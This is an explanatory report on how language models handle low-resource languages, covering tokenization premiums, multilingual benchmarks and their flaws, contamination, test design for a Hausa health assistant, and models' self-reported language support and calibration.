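A language's token premium is the number of tokens a text needs in that language divided by the number its English version needs. Older tokenizers had premiums of up to 15 for some languages, according to *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026). Newer ones vary widely. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Bengali had a premium of 1.56 with the tokenizer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but about 4.5 with the tokenizers of two open models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Every language in the study except English had a premium above 1 with all three. Yoruba, a Nigerian language,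 had the highest premium with GPT-4o's tokenizer even though it uses the Latin alphabet, perhaps because it has many accents and dots and made up little of the tokenizer's training sample.

A developer can change how many tokens a language needs by building the tokenizer from a different sample of text. About a quarter of the text used to build K2 Horizon's tokenizer was Arabic. *Jais 3* reports that the tokenizer needs an average of 1.86 tokens per Arabic word, compared with 4.17 for a tokenizer that OpenAI released in 2023.

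A low token count can mean that a tokenizer discarded text rather than encoded it efficiently. *Inherited Weights* (2026) compared seven tokenizers on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. The tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model, produced low counts for non-Latin scripts because it replaced up to half of the text with a single "unknown" token.

### Price, speed and usable context

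Companies usually charge for each token, and a model writes its answers one token at a time. The context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can process at once, is also measured in tokens. The premium therefore raises the price, slows the answers and reduces how much text fits in the window. The table applies the Bengali premiums to a model with a window of 128,000 tokens, assuming that price and speed per token are the same in every language.

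| | English | Bengali, premium 1.56 | Bengali, premium 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a text that costs $1.00 in English | $1.00 | $1.56 | $4.50 |
| Time for an answer that takes 10 seconds in English | 10 seconds | 16 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Size of the window, in English tokens | 128,000 | 82,000 | 28,000 |

For example, a medical guideline that takes 60,000 tokens in English would fill less than half of this window. Its Bengali translation would take 93,600 tokens at the lower premium and still fit. At the higher premium it would take 270,000, and the user would have to split it into at least three parts.

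An open model that runs on a clinic's own laptop has no charge per token, so it can be the cheapest option even if its premium is high. But the laptop is slow and has little memory, which makes long token sequences especially hard to process. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* points out that people who choose offline models to save money may face the higher premiums.

High premiums also reduce what a model learns. If a developer sets each language's share in tokens, a language with a premium of 4.5 gets less than a quarter of the content that English gets from the same number of tokens. It is hard to say how much this harms quality, because languages with high premiums usually also have little training text.

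### Better tokenizers

The simplest remedy is a larger vocabulary, with room for more words from more languages, but every token needs its own vector. K2 Horizon's larger models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. In the smallest model, the vectors for that many tokens would take up about 385 million weights, while the rest of the model, excluding its output layer, has 880 million. Its developers gave it only 64,256 tokens so that it would fit on a phone. As a result, it needs 16% more tokens than the larger models to encode the same Jais 3 training data. Longpre and colleagues found that training is less efficient with a vocabulary for many languages than with a vocabulary for one, and that the loss is greatest for English. A company whose customers mainly write in English has little commercial reason to accept that loss.

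Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, propose a less demanding fix for existing models. They add new tokens for characters that the old tokenizer split into several pieces, so the same text takes fewer tokens. In a trial with 12 languages and a small Llama model, the shorter encoding often produced nearly the same final internal state as the original. This is promising, but similar internal states don't guarantee equally good answers.

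Byte-level models work directly on bytes instead of a learned vocabulary, so they can represent any word or script. However, their input sequences are longer, and the length still varies by script, since an English letter takes one byte and a Bengali character takes three. Some designs reduce the main computation by first grouping the bytes into larger chunks, but whether this treats languages equally depends on how they form the chunks.

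### Continued training and regional models

A tokenizer can reduce the computation needed to process a language, but it cannot add training text. Developers can make better use of scarce text by taking a model that already works in other languages and continuing its pre-training in the target language. For models with 2 billion weights, Longpre and colleagues found that this worked better than starting from scratch for training runs of fewer than 144 billion tokens, and worse beyond 283 billion. In between, the better choice depended on the language. Hausa has far too little text to reach the lower limit. Meyer and Buys place it among the languages with between 500 million and 5 billion characters in a large web collection. Even with 5 billion characters and one token per character, a developer would have to repeat the text almost 30 times to reach 144 billion tokens.

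Jais 3 is a large-scale example of the approach. The team trained K2 Horizon models on a further 201.5 billion tokens, and the resulting models outscore the originals by 9 to 35 points on Arabic tests. A quarter of the tokens came from K2 Horizon's earlier training data, which helps prevent a model from losing its old skills. Natural Arabic from the web and literature made up only 19%, because, as *Jais 3* explains, it "runs out long before the token budget". Translated and synthetic Arabic made up another 38%.

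If natural text runs out in Arabic, a Hausa project will depend even more on translation. Translated text can teach a model vocabulary and grammar, but its content comes mostly from the English original, so it would do little to supply the facts about Nigeria that Afolabi and colleagues found missing. Translation quality is also hard to check at this scale. For one large set, the Jais Team had people rate only 50 short samples.

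Developers of a regional model can choose the tokenizer's training sample, the filters and the training mix to suit one group of users. The resulting model has a narrower scope. Tucano, for example, fails with other scripts. Building a regional model also takes a lot of computing power. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, report that low-income countries had less than 0.1% of the world's data center capacity in June 2025, although their developers can rent capacity abroad. Starting from an open model reduces the cost, but the project then inherits that model's tokenizer and gaps unless it pays to change them.

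The most direct remedy is more original text. Vaughan reports that 67 volunteers have helped add more than 4,700 non-English web addresses to the list from which Common Crawl starts its search. That is few compared with billions of pages, but one address can lead the crawler to a whole website. For Fijian, which has perhaps 2,000 pages in a crawl, a few good websites could make a noticeable difference.

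## Tests of ability across languages

The amount of text a language has on the web roughly predicts how well a model will handle it. Researchers test this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks given to many models. On exam questions, the strongest models now do almost as well in Yoruba as in English. Cheaper models do much worse, and even the strongest lose some meaning when they translate into languages with little text online. The size of the gap between languages also depends on the benchmark, and many benchmarks have serious flaws.

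### Claude's scores by language

The scores on Anthropic's page for customers come from Global-MMLU, which covers 42 languages. It extends MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam on school, university and professional subjects. The page gives results for English and 14 other languages. These are six of the results, from the late 2026 version of the page.

| Model | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
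|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Each figure is the model's accuracy in the language divided by its accuracy in English. All four models do worst in Yoruba, and the gap is widest for Haiku, the smallest model. Hausa is not among the 14 languages.

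A relative score makes languages easy to compare, but it doesn't show how often the model is wrong. If a model's accuracy in English is A and its relative score in another language is r, its error rate in that language is 1 − r × A. Anthropic does not give A on the page, so the next table uses assumed values of 93% for Fable and 88% for Haiku.

| Model | Assumed accuracy in English | Relative score in Yoruba | Errors in English | Errors in Yoruba |
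|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 98.5% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88% | 87.0% | 12.0% | 23.4% |

Under these assumptions, Fable makes a fifth more errors in Yoruba than in English, while Haiku makes nearly twice as many. Haiku's relative score of 87.0% means that it gets almost one answer in four wrong in Yoruba. Relative scores also don't start at zero, because MMLU questions have four options. If Haiku knew no Yoruba and guessed, it would get about 25% right, which is a relative score of 28%.

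The test conditions may also make the models look better than they are. Anthropic left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model did not answer, up to 1.7% of the questions for any one score. This hardly matters for Haiku in Yoruba, but Fable's shortfall there is only 1.5% and would about double if Fable had got another 1.7% of the questions wrong. The models also ran at maximum effort, which lets them reason at length before answering, so a company that chooses a lower setting to save money may get worse results. Anthropic's older tables used a different test setup, so a higher score in the new table does not by itself show that Claude has improved.

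### Translation into low-resource languages

Most people use a model to write, which is harder than choosing among four options. M-GATE, the August 2026 test by Burkert and colleagues at the translation company RWS, is closer to that use. A model translates English sentences into one of 29 languages and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three smaller models from different companies compare the result with the original and rate from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. The researchers convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and report results for the 50 hardest of their 100 sentences.

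Among 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026, the average score for ten low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for high-resource languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85. On the original scale, 0.51 is a rating of about 3, which means that the core of the message survived but something substantial was lost. The best recent models reach about 0.74 in the low-resource group, a rating of about 4, which means a minor loss. The gap narrowed partly because of a ceiling effect, since scores for French could hardly rise much further, but the improvement in the low-resource group is also large in absolute terms.

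Averages hide wide differences between languages. Across all models, scores were 0.88 in German, 0.30 in Quechua and 0.29 in Fijian. A language's score correlated strongly with the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl (0.86). Maltese was the main exception, scoring about 0.74 despite having very little web text. Burkert and colleagues suggest that Maltese benefits from being an official EU language, which brings institutional support and carefully translated documents.

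The most consistent failure was losing track of who did what. "She dismissed his concerns" would come back as a sentence about his concerns being dismissed, with no mention of who dismissed them. In a clinic, it could matter a great deal whether the doctor or the patient decided to stop the tablets.

Fluent writing is also weak evidence that a model can tell correct grammar from incorrect. For a second task, linguists wrote sentences in each language whose grammar was meant to be hard for models to judge. The two best models judged about 68% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and most models did no better than chance. The same models did far better on ordinary errors, so a user can expect help with common mistakes but not reliable proofreading.

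### Tests in African languages

Tests that focus on African languages show larger gaps than the Claude table, partly because the models tested are older. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) compiles results on AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks in English and 14 African languages, including Hausa. The strongest models in the report, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from early 2025. GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 across the African languages. Gemma 3, an open model small enough for an organization to run on its own hardware, fell from 79.5 to 52.6.

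The gap between English and the African languages depended on the task. GPT-4.1 sorted requests by purpose nearly as well in the African languages (84.4) as in English (87.8), but its mathematics score fell from 82.4 in English to 59.9 in the African languages. A company that tested only the sorting could have judged the model ready for these languages without seeing how much worse it was at mathematics.

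Results also vary between African languages. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) asked speakers to rate 50 translations from English by each of three models from 2024 and 2025. Hausa translations averaged between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5, depending on the model. Translations into Fongbe, which has 2.3 million speakers, averaged between 1.0 and 2.2. The best model for Hausa, GPT-4o Mini, was not the best for Fongbe, so a test in one language cannot show that a model works in African languages generally.

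### What predicts performance in a new language

Nobody can test every model in every language, so it would help to know what makes performance carry over from English. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) studied this with school mathematics, where the right answer does not depend on culture. They turned 100 word problems into templates whose names and numbers can change. Native speakers translated the templates into 14 languages and replaced foreign currencies, units and names with local ones. They tested each model on 20 versions of each template, or 2,000 problems per language, which required the same reasoning in every language.

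The researchers then estimated how several factors changed the odds of a correct answer. They worked in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer, so an effect of 0.77 multiplies the odds by e^0.77, or about 2.2. The table applies their estimates to a model that gets 70% of problems right, with each factor raised by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation in their data).

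| Factor | Effect in log-odds | 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | About +1.8 | 93% |
| Amount of web text in the language | +0.77 | 83% |
| Structural distance from English | −0.25 | 65% |

Larger models and models that reasoned before answering had smaller gaps between high- and low-resource languages, which fits the pattern in the Claude table. In the researchers' own comparison, a model with 32 billion weights performs in Marathi like one with 10 billion in English. Neither size nor reasoning helped much with languages whose grammar is very different from English.

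Enevoldsen and colleagues checked whether these factors could replace a test by removing one language at a time and using the other languages to predict its results. Predictions for a particular model in the missing language were off by about 6 percentage points, which fell to 4.2 points after adding results from only ten templates in that language. The features of a language explained 92% of the differences in difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. A developer can therefore predict that Marathi will be hard, but not which model will do unusually badly in it.

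The method is an easy way to decide where to test next, but it cannot replace testing in Hausa. The study used only open models, and none of its 15 languages has as little web text as Kinyarwanda or Fijian. Mathematics also needs less local knowledge than most things people ask about.

A model's score on a translated mathematics test may measure mathematics more than language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) compared three open models, each with and without extended reasoning. Scores on a translated mathematics contest closely followed scores on a similar contest in English (a correlation of 0.94), but had no visible relation to the models' ratings on LMArena (−0.09), a site where people vote on models' answers. Scores on a round-trip translation test did follow those ratings (0.94). When the researchers read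 one model's mistakes in the translated contest, most were errors of logic, including all of those in French, Russian and Thai.

Six model variants are too few to establish such correlations firmly, and the translation result covers seven languages that all have plenty of text. But the finding is compatible with the one from school mathematics. Enevoldsen and colleagues gave the same problems to the same model in different languages, so the language (or the translation) must account for most of the drop in score. Skorobogat and colleagues compared different models, and the model that is better at mathematics tends to score higher in any language. A translated exam is therefore a poor way to choose between two models for a Hausa app, but a relative score, which measures a model's drop from English to Hausa on that exam, is still informative.

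### Which languages have tests

Many languages have few or no test datasets. Uppadhyay and colleagues audited 51 multilingual benchmarks, which together contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. They report that 36% of the languages appear in only one dataset, so nobody can check results in those languages against a second dataset. (One passage gives a count of 48 languages, which would be 22%.) Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets. The benchmarks cover two of Oceania's more than 1,400 living languages.

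The range of tasks tested is even more uneven. The best-resourced languages have tests in a median of 14 of 15 task categories. The 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 of Joshi and colleagues' scale typically have tests in one to three categories. More than half of the tests for class 0 languages cover translation or sorting text, for example by sentiment. Only 1% test instruction following, which is most of what an assistant does, and safety tests are just as rare.

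The audit counts a dataset once for each language it covers. By this count, 56% of the material is translated from English, 36% was written by people in the language itself, and the rest is partially adapted. The datasets that cover the most languages rely most on translation, and those with the most local content cover few languages. Sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of original material because of projects such as AfroBench. But the developers of the 23 model releases in the audit hardly used these tests, so the best evidence on African languages rarely appears in the documents released with a model.

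### Speech, dialects and mixed language

Most of these tests use standard written language, but many people do not write that way. Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a settled written standard. They excluded Kurdish, for example, because it has two competing standards and two alphabets. Requiring a settled standard makes it possible to judge which sentences are correct, but it leaves out the languages in which users' spelling and vocabulary vary most.

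Tests written in a language, rather than translated into it, do not necessarily test knowledge of its dialects. In *Gold vs. Translation*, a study of five Nordic and Baltic languages, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had three people label each of 500 questions from such tests. Only three questions were labelled by a majority as requiring knowledge of a dialect.

People also mix languages in one message or type their language in Latin letters. Anthropic advises customers to use a language's own script "for optimal results", but a company cannot easily make its users do so. The scores on Anthropic's page do not show how much worse Claude does with Bengali in Latin letters.

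Speech matters most for people who rarely read or write their language. The Fongbe speakers whom Adjovi and colleagues recruited rated their speaking at 4.6 out of 5 on average, but their reading at 3.0 and writing at 2.0. Many Fongbe speakers would presumably rather talk to an assistant than type. The software would then have to recognize their speech before the model could answer, and recognition errors would add to the model's own. M-GATE, Multilingual GSM-Symbolic and AfroBench-Lite do not test spoken input.

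### Translated and native tests

Translation can change what a question measures. Translated text often has unnatural wording, which researchers call translationese, and it keeps the assumptions of the original, so a question about American law is still about American law when translated into Swahili. Translation mistakes can also make a test easier. Enevoldsen and colleagues point to evidence that leaving English units in a mathematics problem inflates scores, which is one reason they replaced the units.

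Thellmann and colleagues gave 29 models both translated tests and native ones (tests that people wrote in the language) to find out when a translated test can replace a native one. The translated test was always MMLU. The native tests included school exams, a citizenship test and a broadcaster's quiz. The two kinds ranked the models in nearly the same order when the native test covered a school or university curriculum (0.89 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is none). Agreement fell to 0.51 for SwedishFacts, a set of questions on Swedish people and events.

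Strong models do well on almost any test, so the researchers also checked whether the translated score added information beyond a model's size and how well it read the language. It clearly did in four of seven comparisons and marginally in two. They found no significant benefit for SwedishFacts, but that was the only native test without multiple-choice answers, so the format may explain part of the result. Still, the result is consistent with the gaps in local knowledge that Afolabi and colleagues found for Nigeria.

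Multiple-choice tests can also miss bad writing. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes models that improved greatly on standard tests after training on machine-translated text. The paper suggests they may also have picked up unnatural phrasing, which doesn't show when a model only has to select an answer.

Supporters of translated tests have good replies based on comparability and cost. Skorobogat and colleagues, who criticize current benchmarks, note that collections of native exams can end up testing German on driving rules and French on something else, so a difference in scores may only reflect harder questions. Writing a good exam in 40 languages also requires experts in each, and without translation most languages would realistically have no test.

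Machine translation may also be good enough for some purposes. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a machine-translated test with a version corrected by professional translators, and the models' relative results hardly changed. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) proposes measuring translation quality first, in as many languages as possible, to see where more expensive tests are most needed. It does not recommend relying on translation quality alone, because that measure predicts performance on some tasks poorly.

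A translated test is adequate for subjects that are the same everywhere, such as arithmetic or anatomy. A developer needs questions from the country itself to test knowledge of local law, public services or which drugs a clinic can obtain.

### Contamination

Old and well-known benchmarks are the most likely to be contaminated, meaning that their test questions have leaked into training text. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for contamination in seven recent models. Their main method uses another model to write nine paraphrases of each question. If the tested model does significantly better on the original wording, it has probably seen that wording before.

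Signs of contamination varied widely by benchmark. They appeared in 67.9% of model and language combinations for PAWS-X, an older test of paraphrases, and in 45.5% for MGSM, an older set of translated mathematics problems. The figure was only 1.7% for Global-MMLU. That low figure is reassuring for the Claude table, although the seven models tested may not be the ones in it.

Low figures are less reassuring for low-resource languages. The method needs good paraphrases, and if the model that writes them is bad at the language, leaked questions could go unnoticed. Different methods can also disagree. Earlier studies found that all seven models they checked had probably seen FLORES, a widely used translation test, but the paraphrase method flagged only 1.2% of combinations.

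A model that has seen a leaked test in English may also do better on its translations. If it remembers the answers only in English, its English accuracy rises and the relative score makes the gap with Yoruba look larger than it is. If the memory also helps in Yoruba, both scores rise and the gap may look too small.

New questions are the best protection against models having already seen a test's questions. Enevoldsen and colleagues can generate millions of new problems from their templates, and models scored 3.1 percentage points lower on the new versions than on the originals. Burkert and colleagues keep their questions private but must still send them to the companies whose models they test.

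### Automated judges

Because fluent speakers are expensive to hire, many researchers use another language model to grade written answers. This is a problem when the judge is also weak in the language. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), four judges rated translations involving African languages. Their correlation with human ratings was between 0.22 and 0.46, depending on the judge and its instructions, which is too low to trust a judge on any single answer.

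Older automatic measures, which compare a translation with a reference version, also have problems. In the study by Adjovi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest for Hausa on every automatic measure that the researchers compared with the human ratings, but the speakers preferred GPT-4o Mini. The references were also poor. When the researchers checked 50 of them, mainly to look for problems with Fongbe, they found garbled characters and a Chinese sentence labeled as Fongbe. A good translation would score badly against such a reference.

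M-GATE avoids much of this because its judges compare two English texts. On a sample of 300 results, their average rating had a correlation of 0.78 with the average rating of three professional linguists, and the correlation was just as high for low-resource languages. But nobody looks at the Fijian text itself. A clumsy translation into Fijian can come back as good English, and when the meaning is lost, readers cannot tell from the score whether it was lost in the translation into Fijian or in the translation back.

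### A test for one planned deployment

General benchmarks can help a company draw up a shortlist, but they cannot tell it whether its own product will work. Suppose a company plans a Hausa assistant for health workers in northern Nigeria. A sound test could go as follows:

1. Collect real questions from health workers, in the dialects, spellings and mixtures of Hausa and English they actually use. If the product accepts speech, record them. The project in Rwanda gathered thousands of questions from health workers, so this is feasible.
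2. Have clinicians write down what a correct answer must contain under Nigerian guidelines, and which answers would be dangerous.
3. Run the questions through the finished product, with the same model, settings and instructions that users will get, and run matched English versions for comparison.
4. Have two people who know both Hausa and medicine grade the answers separately, without knowing which system wrote them, and count dangerous answers on their own.
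5. Decide in advance which results would stop the launch. Keep the questions private and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

A test with more questions supports stronger conclusions. If a model correctly answers a share p of n independent questions, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The last column shows how common dangerous answers could still be if the test found none.

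| Questions | Margin if 90% are correct | Margin if 80% are correct | Dangerous answers, upper limit if none appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | ±17 points | ±23 points | 22% |
| 100 | ±5.9 points | ±7.8 points | 3.0% |
| 400 | ±2.9 points | ±3.9 points | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | ±2.5 points | 0.3% |

A test of 12 questions, the number Gabriel and colleagues used in Hausa, can detect a very large gap but little else. About 400 questions would be a reasonable minimum for measuring overall accuracy. Even 400 is few for measuring the rate of dangerous answers, because a low rate still matters. At a rate of 0.7%, a model that answers 1,000 questions a day would give seven dangerous answers daily.

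Asking the same questions in both languages makes the comparison with English more precise. Suppose the assistant gets 368 of 400 questions right in English and 340 of 400 in Hausa, a gap of 7 percentage points. If the questions were different in each language, the margin of error on that gap would be about 4.4 points. If the questions were the same, and the assistant got 40 of them right only in English and 12 only in Hausa, the margin would fall to about 3.5 points.

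Rewording the same questions improves precision much less than writing new ones. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that extra versions of their 100 templates improved it only slightly, and that halving the error would take 400 templates. Ranking several similar systems takes even more material. Adjovi and colleagues needed 2,500 sentences before their automatic rankings of translation systems became stable.

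A company can afford this grading. If two people each graded 400 answers in each of two languages, they would produce 1,600 grades, which would take 80 hours at three minutes per grade.

### The New Delhi pledge

In February 2026, several large developers promised more testing across languages as part of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's IT minister announced at the India AI Impact Summit. According to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*, the companies include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. One of the two commitments concerns evaluation across languages and cultures. The Sunday Guardian reported that it includes developing tools and benchmarks for underrepresented languages and regions.

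Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the pledge "clear, albeit nonbinding" and credit it to years of research and advocacy.

There is little public evidence so far that the companies have changed their practice. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026), a brief on tests for severe risks, cites the commitments but describes multilingual coverage as still limited. The audit of 51 benchmarks also cites the commitments, and most of its authors work at Microsoft, one of the signatories. Its public database of benchmarks is useful, although it mainly documents which tests are missing. Anthropic's language table is weaker evidence of change, because the company published similar tables before the summit.

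## Whether models recognize the languages they handle badly

Models give inconsistent answers about which languages they support, and they rarely decline to answer in a language they handle badly. This makes it unsafe to rely on an assistant to reveal its own weak languages. Yet few people who want help in Hausa will look up a benchmark first. They are more likely to ask the assistant whether it speaks Hausa, or to start typing and assume that it will warn them if its Hausa is poor.

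### Asking a model for its languages

In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked five models which languages they support. The paper describes today's models as having "incidental multilingualism", meaning that they handle many languages as a side effect of training on uneven web text, without their developers aiming for a particular standard in each one. Such a model has no agreed list of supported languages to report.

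The researchers asked the model for a list of languages with their standard codes, wording the request in 20 ways, all in English. They then had the model write a sentence in each language it listed and ran the sentences through GlotLID, a program that identifies languages. A language counted as confirmed if GlotLID recognized it.

| Model | Listed at least once | Listed every time | Confirmed at least once | Confirmed every time |
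|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 187 | 28 | 134 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 187 | 38 | 140 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 183 | 1 | 134 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 41 | 7 | 35 | 7 |

Depending on the wording, Llama 4 Maverick listed anywhere from one language to 183. Meta's model card names 12.

The "every time" columns are a harsh measure, because one odd reply can sharply lower the total. Llama's shortest list would have reduced its total to one even if the other 19 lists had been identical. The prompts asked for language codes, so some of the longest lists may reproduce the standard set of two-letter codes, which covers a little over 180 languages.

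Checking with GlotLID removed 53 languages from GPT-5.4's total and 47 from Claude's. Some of these removals are probably GlotLID errors, since it gave exactly the right code for only 81.4% of reference samples in known languages.

A model that lists few languages is not necessarily weak. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite listed the fewest, but when asked for longer texts in class 0 languages, it used the requested language more often than the other four models.

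Mukherjee and colleagues also asked each model whether it could write or speak particular languages, as most users would. They scored only the languages in which the model had already produced a recognizable sentence. GPT-5.4 answered yes for 99.5% of its scored languages and Llama 4 Maverick for 64.0%. A model that always answered yes would have scored 100%, so the test can't show how often a model wrongly answers yes, which is more dangerous for a Hausa speaker than wrongly answering no.

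Some models said they couldn't handle languages that they could partly handle. Claude Opus 4.6 answered no when asked about Acehnese, an Indonesian language, and then correctly translated an Acehnese sentence into English. The paper treats this as a contradiction, but reading a language is easier than writing it. GPT-5.4 said it couldn't handle Tagalog only because the researchers had accidentally asked about "Q34057", a database code, instead of naming the language.

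*The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) describes a public dashboard that shows test results for up to 200 languages. The dashboard is a better source than the model itself for finding out which languages the model handles badly, although a user has to know that it exists.

### Attempts and results in 203 languages

Mukherjee and colleagues then gave the models tasks in up to 203 languages. The models wrote short stories, held conversations with a language learner, translated to and from English, and wrote computer programs from instructions in each language. They usually attempted more than 94% of these requests, and often more than 98%. Only the open models regularly declined. In a separate test, the researchers asked for longer texts in 141 of the languages.

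| Model | Programs that were valid code | Programs that passed tests | Translation from English (chrF++) | Long texts in the requested language, class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 76.0% | 35.4 | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.5% | 85.5% | 30.0 | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.5% | 64.5% | 31.0 | 89.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.7% | 65.1% | 27.6 | 69.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 86.9% | 59.4% | 25.0 | 76.5% |

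The chrF++ score measures how closely a translation matches a reference version, from 0 to 100. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) use 45 as one of two minimum scores for a usable translation. No model averaged as high as 45 when translating from English, although the two studies used different texts.

Other evidence suggests that models rarely decline to answer. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, declined 1.5% of the questions in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash never declined.

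The 203-language study has several limits:

- Another model translated the prompts, often badly. An automatic quality score averaged 0.49 for class 0 languages and 0.82 for class 4. Prompt quality correlated only modestly with success, so bad prompts probably explain some of the failures but not most of them.
- The story and translation prompts explicitly allowed the model to decline, but the published prompts for conversation and code did not.
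- The questions about supported languages were all in English, and a Hausa speaker who asked in Hausa might get different answers.
- The five models are not direct equivalents, since Flash-Lite is a light, cheap model and Opus is not. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 may do better.

The researchers also call their work a position piece, "intended to provoke discussion", and they chose the examples of contradictions to support their argument. The finding that models rarely decline is more convincing than those examples because it covers many languages and tasks.

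### Replies in the wrong language

Sometimes a model doesn't reply in the language the user wants, and the user may be unable to read even a correct answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) calls this language confusion and introduces a test for it in 15 languages. The whole reply may be in the wrong language, or only a line or a word. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) found that a small Llama 3 model often switched language between lines, mostly to English. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) considers language confusion arguably more fundamental than task scores.

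Models also substitute languages other than English. In the Hausa experiment by Gabriel and colleagues, a small Llama model answered a substantial minority of the questions in Swahili, which is unrelated to Hausa. Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model to translate into Kurmanji, a Kurdish language usually written in Latin letters, and both produced Sorani, which is usually written in Arabic script.

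Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT replies in the wrong language more than 40 million times a day, based on an error rate of at least 2% on the 15-language test and 2 billion queries a day. But many everyday queries are in English, where such errors are presumably rare, so the true number could be much lower.

A language identifier can detect these errors, but it doesn't measure the quality of a reply. It would pass a fluent Hausa reply that told a tuberculosis patient to stop taking the tablets. For class 0 languages, Qwen 3.5 397B wrote about three-quarters of its long texts in the requested language. But in the round-trip translation test by Skorobogat and colleagues, it scored only 43.7 in African and South American languages with little text, compared with 75.4 for the best model.

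Mixing languages can also lower the accuracy of teams of AI agents. In a small demonstration by Mukherjee and colleagues, seven agents with roles such as doctor and lawyer answered exam questions together. They scored 75.0% when they all used English and 67.5% when each used a different language. The agents also rated one another's answers, and nearly all of them gave low ratings to the agents working in Quechua and Zulu. The Quechua and Zulu answers may have been worse, but the experiment did not test this.

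### Confidence and accuracy across languages

Even if a model can't describe how well it handles each language, its confidence might reveal when it is likely to be wrong. On a multiple-choice question, a model gives each option a probability, and researchers treat the highest probability as its confidence. A well-calibrated model, for example, correctly answers about 80% of the questions on which its confidence is 80%. Chat users don't see these numbers, but a deployer's software can use them to hold back answers with low confidence.

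*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared confidence with accuracy in eight families of open models. For Llama 3, the average gap between the two was 4.6 percentage points in English and 23.1 in other languages, where its confidence was generally too low. Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English.

Confidence can be of little use even when the gap is small. Llama 3's gap in Yoruba was only 8.2 points, but it got just 27.4% of the questions right, barely more than by guessing. Software can use confidence to hold back bad answers only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence 80% of the time in English but only 58% in Yoruba, compared with 50% by chance.

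Post-training can increase overconfidence. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which small models were trained to follow instructions, using data mainly in well-resourced languages. In one case, accuracy across 42 languages rose from 32.6% to 37.2%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 5 points to 32. Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability on the other options, reduced the gap to about 4 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

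A model's wording is also an unreliable guide to whether its answer is correct. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted models to express how certain they were. When GPT-4o expressed strong certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. The study covered no low-resource languages.

### Teaching models to decline

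Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, found that abstention methods developed for English worked much less well in low-resource languages. One method prompts the model to state its confidence as a number. In those languages, the Aya model gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question.

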